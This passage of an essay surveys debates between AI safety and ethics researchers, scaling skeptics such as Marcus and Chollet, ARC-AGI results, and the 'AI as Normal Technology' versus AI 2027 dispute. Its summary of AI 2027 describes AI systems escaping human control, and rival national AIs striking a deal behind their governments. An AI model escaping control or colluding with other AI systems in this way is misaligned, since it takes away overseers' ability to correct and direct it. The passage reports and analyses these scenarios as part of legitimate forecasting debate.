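Neither study tested what happens to money or legislators' time, which is where many ethics scholars see the problem. Reading one headline does not stop anybody from caring about another, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on two projects. Attention to AI risk may increase the total money and time available. A group of European legislators wrote their own letter in response to the pause letter, although they doubted its warnings about extinction. The student speculated that this had sped up the European Union's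 AI Act, but nobody has shown that it did.

People with compatible concerns can still favor conflicting policies. A commenter on the student's survey pointed out that some people who worry about extinction have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, because fewer competitors would mean less of a race. That would concentrate power, which ethics scholars count among the present harms. The student replied that competition law and taxes could deal with the concentration. They might, but a legislature would have to pass both sets of laws.

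The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make the public care less about bias or surveillance. It is still unclear whether such warnings have reduced ethics scholars' funding or influence, and Bristow and colleagues note that some safety writers dispute that any imbalance exists. Bristow and colleagues also report that some ethics scholars would like safety writers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. Safety writers could admit this without giving up any part of their argument.

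### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two fields work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model that checked relevance to narrow these to 6,442. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The similar counts are some evidence that safety has not crowded ethics out of these conferences, although two of the twelve specialize in ethics.

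They then built a network of authors with more than one paper, linking any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links connect people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links. These percentages imply that about half of all links would stay within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field, so researchers do tend to write with others in their own field.

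The divide between the two fields is probably less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages are consistent only if the network has two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller must have placed at least some mixed authors on one side or the other. If someone who works mostly on safety and partly on fairness was placed on the safety side, a paper they wrote with a pure safety researcher counts as collaboration within the field. But a single keyword can make an author mixed, so the label may exaggerate how many people work on both.

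Roytburg and Miller's most striking finding is that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This is weak evidence of a divide, because the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few prolific people connect the whole network, whatever the boundary between the fields. In the abstract, and again in the version published in conference proceedings (2026), they write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results the figure is for authors. Better evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

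These numbers don't measure hostility, since people tend to write papers with colleagues who share their department and methods. A surgeon and an epidemiologist may both study cancer for decades without writing a paper together, even if there is no hostility between them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship shows social and institutional separation, but not whether researchers learn from one another's work.

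Separation of this kind can be neglect rather than stereotyping. Neglecting a field means having no particular view of it or not having learned what it contains, while stereotyping it means holding a false view. Janis listed stereotyping as a symptom of groupthink. It is harder to correct than neglect, because a person who already believes that ethics scholars are only playing politics has a reason not to read them. Neglect can still do harm, as it did in the pause letter's footnote, and it can conceal contempt. The only way to tell neglect from contempt is to look at what people write when they do mention the other field.

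Commenters on safety forums disagree about how safety researchers view AI ethics. In one thread, a commenter thought that safety researchers were neutral to positive about the field, while some well-known ethics scholars were critical of them. Another had the impression from safety people's posts that they consider fairness research "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive". A third said that might be the average mood online, but that plenty of people who worry about AI risk wanted a truce. The first commenter added that anonymous trolls viciously attack ethics scholars on Twitter, and that some of the scholars may understandably associate the trolls with safety writers.

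Low regard for fairness research would be a judgment about its importance. That judgment might be poor, and it would hurt the researchers, but it would not imply that they are evil or stupid. Ethics scholars have published harsher things about safety writers. Bristow and colleagues cite a 2023 essay in which Bender treated the other side's concerns as worthless. They also mention critics who reject the idea of bridging the divide, though they believe these critics are a minority.

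### Joint work since the letter

In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, called in a joint letter for American laws against both present harms and emerging threats. Bristow and colleagues list other joint efforts from that period, including open letters supporting restrictions on deepfakes and legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.

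Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Its contributors include Hinton and Russell, but also Acemoglu, Narayanan, Kapoor and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold the makers of AI systems accountable. Strubell, whose estimate of carbon emissions Bender and colleagues had used in 2021, contributed too. Roytburg and Miller cite the report as an example of concentrating on technical control and largely neglecting bias. That is too harsh, because the report has a section on bias.

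Roytburg and Miller presented their study at a conference that covers both safety and ethics, though they note that its call for papers still puts the two in separate tracks. They recommend review panels drawn from both fields and tests that a model could pass only by being both hard to misuse and fair to different groups.

The Future of Life Institute has also changed its demands. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on development until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, whereas its 2023 letter left the safety rules to laboratories and independent experts. In March 2026 it published a declaration warning that companies might replace people in ever more roles and concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions". Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had accused the institute in 2023 of ignoring harms that included the concentration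 of power.

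## Gary Marcus and François Chollet, skeptics of scaling

Gary Marcus and François Chollet doubt that making language models larger will by itself produce general intelligence, as do LeCun and several ethics scholars. But Marcus and Chollet published problems that they expected language models to fail, so readers can compare their predictions with the results.

Companies "scale" a language model by giving it more parameters, training text and computing power. The scaling hypothesis is that models will keep getting more capable this way, perhaps until they match people.

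Marcus thinks language models lack a world model, an internal account of what exists, where it is and what causes what. Training them on more text teaches them more about how people string words together, but he thinks it doesn't give them a world model. He expects a successful system to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, an older approach in which a program applies rules to explicit statements.

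Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, objects to how the field measures intelligence. He distinguishes skill, which a system can gain by practicing a task enough, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns to do something new. A larger model has more skills, but that doesn't show it will do better on a problem unlike any in its training.

### The failures Marcus listed

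In January 2020, Marcus published a list of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. It described someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos as speaking fluent Creole. Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in whether a machine could learn language from data alone, with no built-in knowledge. He wrote that "so far it has failed" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

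In June 2022, Scott Alexander gave nine of these problems to the newest version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. The model solved between five and seven, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried a similar version of each problem, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

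He then tried six problems from an article in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticized the original GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The newer version got this problem right and scored 4.5 out of 6 overall. The half point was for a problem about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. The model had him wear the bathing suit to court, but added that he would have to explain himself.

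Alexander saw a cycle in which somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that a new model fails at trivial tasks and says these tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder tasks. He expected the cycle to continue but stressed that this did not make Marcus wrong. Engineers, he noted, could have fixed one silly habit after another in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent. But he argued that Marcus's examples could not be evidence of a permanent deficiency if the next model kept getting them right.

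Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no reason to think the general problems had gone away. He listed six of them, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He explained that his evidence was thin because OpenAI had promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never provided it, so they had to rely on about 150 examples that a stranger on Twitter ran for them.

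Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could not detect new mistakes. Because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, this method can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try. Davis reran the full set of questions from the article and found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with some backsliding.

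Marcus and Davis had also chosen their questions selectively, trying them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and discarding those it answered sensibly, without recording how many. They disclosed this and said that the questions were not a representative sample. Neither test could show how often the models failed.

In *Will Future Deep Learning Models…*, Pinker defended the questions as a way to probe whether human language works as GPT-3 does. On this view, Marcus and Davis's case did not depend on models continuing to fail particular questions. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but Marcus had also used the failures to argue about where the field should invest, and for that argument it matters whether bigger models get the questions right.

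### What they thought the odds were

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting unrestricted access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. A 2023 LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. This result fits Alexander's cycle but would not have settled the bet, which was about new failures.

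Alexander made a more general case in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and reasoned badly. GPT-3 had about 100 billion and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander said that nobody knows how many parameters a human brain has, but gave 100 trillion as an estimate he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain. Since both models were far smaller than a brain and the larger one reasoned better, he could not see how anyone could conclude from them that a brain-sized model would fail.

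Alexander also doubted that people have a separate faculty for modeling the world. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He thought she was using the same mental processes as an adult, only less well. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria with people who had little schooling. Luria told one Uzbek peasant that bears are always white in places with constant snow, then named such a place and asked what color its bears were. The peasant refused to guess without having seen them. Alexander suspected that the brain starts by matching simple patterns and builds up to deeper ones, until the deepest amount to a world model. He put the chance that he was right at close to 50%.

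In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Luria's interviews would matter only if the goal were to copy people exactly, flaws included. He argued that people are bad at arithmetic, but nobody would call a machine generally intelligent for making arithmetic errors. In his view, AI should do better than people where people are weak. He also gave his own probabilities for two of Alexander's forecasts.

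| Forecast about the first artificial general intelligence | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will reach it without any further paradigm shift | 40% | 10% |
| Developers will reach it without deliberately adding symbol manipulation | 66% | 20% |

Both men therefore thought that AI would probably need at least one fundamentally new idea. They disagreed about how confident anyone could be, and about whether the new idea would be the one Marcus had advocated for years. Marcus offered to treat both forecasts as bets, but it could be hard to say who won. He would count it as a paradigm shift if developers made the language model one component of a larger system with a separate memory for explicit statements. Companies now sell language models that keep notes in files and write programs to do their calculations, and either side could claim that as a victory.

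Marcus justifiably objected when Alexander wrote that Marcus thought GPT's failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus had called them evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Alexander said that he had used "prove" loosely but changed it because Marcus felt misrepresented. He also said that he was discussing Marcus in particular partly because Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. He took this as a sign that he should stop, and did.

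### The image bet

Alexander had made a related bet about image generators in June 2022 with Vitor, a reader of his blog. The generators were bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a picture as a written description specifies. A generator asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, for example, might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that fixing this would require something close to general intelligence.

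They agreed on five descriptions, such as a stained-glass library scene in which a raven carrying a key perches on a woman's shoulder. On June 1, 2025, the best available generator would produce ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for at least three of the five descriptions. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander declared victory three months later, but professional data labelers who examined the pictures granted him only one of the five, and he withdrew the claim. In January 2024, the labelers granted him two. In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander announced the win in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). He admitted that GPT-4o still failed on a harder request, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball,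 a newspaper, and a raven holding a key. He compared this failure to that of a person who hears a long list once and can't keep all of it in mind.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but rejected his wider conclusion. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He suspected that companies had trained their models on descriptions Alexander had published years earlier. He offered a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

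Marcus was right that Alexander had overstated the result. Alexander's opening sentence said the bet had been that AI would "master image compositionality", which five pictures can't establish. But Marcus did not mention that Alexander himself had described a failure of the same kind. Alexander pointed this out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* and said that GPT-4o also succeeded on new descriptions of similar difficulty, which counts against the suspicion about training data.

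Vitor conceded too, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and announced, retracted and re-announced the result without consulting him. Alexander agreed that he had behaved badly toward "a real person who deserved to be consulted" and apologized. Marcus called Vitor a "rando" in the comments on Alexander's post.

### Doubting scaling without dismissing the danger

Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. He worries that companies are widely deploying language models he considers unreliable, and this concern does not depend on machines becoming generally intelligent.

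Chollet shares Marcus's doubts about scaling but drew a different conclusion about regulation. In a November 2023 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Chollet said governments might need to act against reckless uses of AI and monopolistic companies. But he called limits on the size of models "pointless", comparing them to limits on the size of databases. Marcus does not oppose AI regulation and Chollet opposes only some forms of it, so it would be inaccurate for safety writers to group them as opponents of regulation.

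Marcus has since argued with people who expect general intelligence within a few years. In 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, including Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and may go on to destroy humanity. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a January 2026 Guardian report, says that Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction and some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. By then Kokotajlo had said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and he and his co-authors had moved their estimate for fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s. The delay supported Marcus's doubts about the date but not his claim that current methods will fall short, since a forecaster can push back a date and still expect the same method to succeed.

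Other opponents claim that general intelligence already exists. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered a 2026 Nature essay that made this claim. They argued that the term originally meant flexible competence across many unfamiliar environments, and that writers who base the claim on standard tests have quietly redefined it. In a talk to the Royal Society, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus said that investors had bet "literally a trillion dollar" on general intelligence being close. He added that scaling laws are observed trends, which can stop, and that the trend had already begun to fade.

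Some safety writers agree with him about language models. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on a September 2025 LessWrong post about rapid progress toward general intelligence, wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to it. He still gave them about a 20% chance of leading to a transformative technology or even killing everyone.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

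An intelligence explosion would start with an AI system slightly better than people at designing AI, and each system would build a better one until machines were far more capable than people. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that this could not happen because a mind's abilities depend on its body, environment and culture, so a brilliant person raised in the jungle would not invent physics. He also argued that science already improves itself, through better instruments and education, yet progresses at a steady pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing.

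Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his research institute, MIRI. Chollet had complained on Twitter that he was getting only "braindead arguments and insults". Yudkowsky said that if this was so, Chollet deserved better, and then quoted and answered the essay passage by passage.

His most careful reply concerns the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing averaged over all possible problems. Chollet had concluded from it that general intelligence does not exist and that every intelligence is specialized for some set of problems.

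Yudkowsky illustrated the reply with a coin that may be biased. One way to predict the flips is always to give heads a 73% chance. This works perfectly if the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, and badly for most other coins. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used for cases where the bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

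(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

With no flips yet, the rule gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, about 2/3. Within a few hundred flips, it predicts almost as well as someone who knew the bias from the start, whatever the bias is.

If every possible sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, tails would follow a thousand heads in a row just as often as another head would, so you could learn nothing about the next flip from past ones. Laplace's rule would then do no better on average than always predicting 50%. The theorem describes this situation because it gives worlds without any pattern the same weight as worlds with one.

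But the real world has patterns, and some predictors can handle more of them than others. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, though the theorem still holds. Similarly, people can live on the Moon for a few days and an octopus cannot, because people can work out how an unfamiliar place behaves.

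This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, since a mind can be more general than a human mind without being good at every conceivable problem. Chollet could still be right that a new AI system would need a lot of experience before surpassing people in practice. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience doesn't mean needing enough to slow the system down. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days.

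The Go example is weaker than it looks because the rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games without touching the outside world, whereas an AI system studying medicine would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Yudkowsky saw no sharp division between the two kinds of problem, but allowed that somebody might argue for one. He also said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an intelligence explosion would happen. He broadly agreed with Chollet that science has not sped up in recent decades, though he blamed bureaucracy.

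Other readers were blunter about Chollet's essay. Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by it, partly because of its use of the theorem, but found "some valuable critiques" in it. In the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter wrote that Chollet's work on Keras was a reason to take him seriously, then explained why they thought the essay was poor.

### ARC-AGI and the Patel interview

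In 2019 Chollet published a test to measure intelligence as he defined it, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule, such as every shape falling to the bottom, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and Chollet kept some of them secret so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

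In 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet, who had just helped launch a prize of about $1 million for solving the test. Patel asked why the best language model wouldn't master it within a year, as models had mastered other tests. Chollet said this was an empirical question, but he doubted it would happen. He thought models did well on other tests largely by memorizing and that larger ones memorized more. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with program search, in which a computer looks for a short program that reproduces the examples.

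Patel asked Chollet why a model with enough skills to do most jobs shouldn't count as intelligent. Chollet agreed that memorizing could automate many jobs and might be enough in a world that never changed, but said the real world keeps producing situations that nobody has seen before. Patel answered with the example of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that one of Google's models had learned to translate. Chollet replied that a model that could really learn so efficiently would also solve his puzzles, which are much simpler.

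A listener who shared Chollet's doubts posted detailed notes on a forum popular with effective altruists and identified two points on which Chollet's disagreement with Patel depended. Patel judged intelligence by results, while Chollet judged it by how a system gets them. Patel's friends in the industry thought that adding deliberate reasoning would be easy once models were large enough, whereas Chollet thought it was the hard part. The second is more useful because events could settle it.

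Safety writers' responses disappointed the listener. Readers of LessWrong initially voted down a post encouraging them to take Chollet seriously, and the listener thought that people in the San Francisco Bay Area treated doubts about language models as an out-group view. The listener also thought that AI safety work mattered much less if Chollet was right. An AI safety researcher who also expected language models to plateau disagreed. He compared general AI to dangerous aliens who will almost certainly reach Earth one day. If what an astronomer took for the aliens turns out to be meteors, people again don't know when the aliens will come, but they still have to prepare. He added that Chollet expected general AI between 2038 and 2048.

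Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI using a very large amount of computing. In a comment that Willison quotes, Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He noted that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Patel was right about how soon a model would do well. But the jump came from a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, so it is poor evidence that size alone would have been enough.

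Chollet co-founded the foundation that runs the prize, which has since released harder versions of the test. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts the test-taker in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. People can solve all of them, while the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test was released. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. On the original test, the best models now score about 98%.

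OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says that it is not claiming Astra is generally intelligent, and Marcus disputes that it is, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). The same model scored much higher with better software around it, which Marcus and Chollet can cite as a sign that size isn't everything. Still, anyone who took the low scores as evidence of a limit on this kind of AI has to accept the high ones as evidence against that limit.

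### What a failed prediction counts against

Alexander mostly treated Marcus's failed examples as evidence about one claim. He went further when he joked that a post by Marcus listing what AI can't do "feels like a concerning sign", like a character in a Greek tragedy boasting that even Zeus can't harm him. By that reasoning, Marcus's record is a reason to expect the opposite of what he says. This is a fair way to guess whether the next model will solve a particular puzzle, but not whether general intelligence needs a new idea, because no model's results have settled that question.

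Safety writers have treated failed predictions on their own side in a similar way. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that Dario Amodei had been "definitively" wrong to predict that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not treat the error as a reason to stop following Amodei. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster graded her own predictions for the year and found that some had been too cautious. By contrast, the listener who took notes on Patel's interview thought that people who had staked everything on scaling should no longer be deferred to if Chollet turned out to be right.

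Alexander has described Marcus's views with mixed accuracy. He corrected the word "prove" in 2022, but in 2025 he wrote that Marcus had "declared that scaling had failed" in 2020, leaving out Marcus's qualifier "so far". Yudkowsky quoted Chollet at such length that readers could check his replies. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to motive or stupidity. Alexander called Marcus "a legend" and himself "a dumb pattern-matcher", which was partly a joke at Marcus's expense but hardly contemptuous.

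Alexander came closest to generalizing about a group when he described "it's-not-true-intelligence objectors" who move on to new tasks whenever AI masters the old ones. Marcus answered that his goals had stayed the same since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. He also named a dozen other researchers with similar concerns, including Bender and Gebru, and complained that Alexander had made him look like a lone crusader. He promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a larger model built without new ideas could watch whole films and explain the characters' motives and when to laugh.

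Alexander ended the exchange in 2022, but only after two long posts in a week. He and Marcus were arguing again three years later. In his published reply, Alexander did not accept Marcus's offer of a bet running to the end of 2027.

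## "AI as Normal Technology" and the authors of AI 2027

Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence, and he dismissed the scenario *AI 2027* as fiction. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with it for different reasons. They expect AI to keep improving indefinitely, but they don't think that progress in the laboratory will quickly transform the wider world or that people will lose control of AI. They published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, by coincidence two weeks after *AI 2027*, and commentators soon presented the two as rival visions of the future. The two teams argued for months, and in November they published an article together.

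### The case for treating AI as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but remained under human control. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

Their main reason is that AI methods, products and adoption move at different speeds. Researchers may invent a better method in months, but companies have to turn it into a reliable product, and people and institutions have to reorganize their work around the product. Electricity went through the same stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed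 how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. In an earlier study of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a sepsis detection tool from Epic, a medical software company, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one sign of sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

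They also think that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another tool, so they compare it with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent. Many safety writers assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they concentrate on aligning it to use that power as people would want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

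Narayanan and Kapoor think this is possible without solving alignment. Companies can audit systems before using them, monitor them in operation, install automatic cut-offs, and give each system access only to what its task requires. They doubt that anyone can build a model that criminals can't misuse, because the model often lacks the relevant context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief. Spam filters and secure browsers are better defenses because they work regardless of who wrote the email.

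"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Its proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and more competition among AI developers, including through open models. It rejects nonproliferation, the policy of restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI, because that would concentrate control in a few places where one failure could do great harm. The paper acknowledges that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to contain if its view of superintelligence is wrong, but it would still cautiously promote them while preparing to change course.

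### The scenario in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* as a story with alternative endings. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI agents in the scenario surpass people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race involving corporate espionage. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, describes how companies set off an intelligence explosion by using AI to speed up AI research, until the systems work out how to escape human control. In the better ending, a mediocre system of control keeps humanity alive long enough to muddle through. In the worse one, the American and Chinese AIs, which each government relies on for defense against the other, make a deal. By 2035, robots are spreading through the solar system,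 and bioengineered creatures descended from people sit in office-like surroundings approving of everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the scenario could plausibly begin in 2027 but was faster than they expected. At publication, the median estimates of the three who later wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor ranged from 2028 to 2031.

### Six theses and the essay they came from

Alexander and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They attributed six theses to "AI as Normal Technology" and argued against each one. Their summaries of the theses are fairly accurate, though some are worded more strongly than the original.

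| Thesis, as the reply states it | What Narayanan and Kapoor had written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse | Diffusion takes decades and is slowest in high-consequence tasks | Accurate as a heading, but not as explained |
| AI progress has strict "speed limits" | They use this phrase, mainly about products and adoption | Mostly accurate |
| Superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" | It is "incoherent as usually conceptualized" | Mostly accurate |
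| Control without alignment is sufficient | The main defenses belong outside the model, but alignment has some uses | Slightly too strong |
| Policymakers can put "speculative" risks last | Catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and resilience is the right approach to catastrophic risks | An interpretation, which the reply acknowledges |
| Nobody should prepare for distant risks | Nobody can usefully imagine what follows the next stage, but governments should watch for warning signs | Too strong |

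The worst misrepresentation comes in the discussion of the first thesis. Two days before the team began writing, the chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and people soon went back to asking it for facts. The team asks how this could happen in Narayanan and Kapoor's world, where "everyone is so scared of small inaccuracies" that technology takes decades to spread.

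Narayanan and Kapoor did not describe such a world. They predicted slow diffusion in "high-consequence tasks", where mistakes can be serious, as when a tool misses two thirds of sepsis cases. They also discussed chatbots that went wrong in public, including an early version of Microsoft's Bing, and wrote that these "were not highly consequential applications". They would presumably have said the same of Grok. In ordinary settings, they expected delay because people and organizations are slow to change their habits, not because they are afraid. The team could easily have avoided this error, since it had quoted the sentence about high-consequence tasks just before the passage on Grok.

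The reply's evidence is better than its paraphrase. The AI 2027 team argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious. Hospitals took years to buy prediction software, but doctors began consulting ChatGPT without asking anyone. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer that such totals include harmless tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures for doctors differ mostly because the surveys asked about different things, so neither shows how common dangerous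 reliance is.

The reply's stronger point is that the crucial users in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using AI, so the obstacles that slow AI adoption in a hospital hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified. The *AI 2027* team appreciated their honesty about this but pointed out that nobody can dismiss an arms race without considering the military.

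### Driving lessons, super-sized machines and Mossad

Narayanan and Kapoor had used self-driving cars to show how the world limits the speed of development. The cars took over two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. The AI 2027 team answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay must come from machines learning inefficiently from data, which may improve. This is only part of an answer, because Narayanan and Kapoor had also attributed the delay to safety. Developers could expand their road tests only gradually, and even an efficient learner has to show that it is safe. One commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison because beginners steer correctly without anyone explaining the counterintuitive movements, so people may already have much of the skill before their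 first lesson.

The two sides are closer on self-improving AI than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI 2027 team said its forecast also had no sudden jumps, only a very steep curve, which it compared to the face of Mount Everest.

The phrase "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor think. In their guide they wrote that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". But the phrase leaves out their view that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing.

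The AI 2027 team ridiculed the claim that superintelligence is incoherent by citing a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines". The parody uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. One argument is that size has many dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a man. Another is that a man standing on a train is larger than the train alone. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The team adds that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

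This is a good answer to the argument that intelligence can't be put on a single scale, because a comparison can be unclear in close cases and obvious in extreme ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor had called power the more important point. The joke about the man on the train is relevant to power, since a person with a train can do more than a person without one. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, which is about whether the person will stay in charge of the train.

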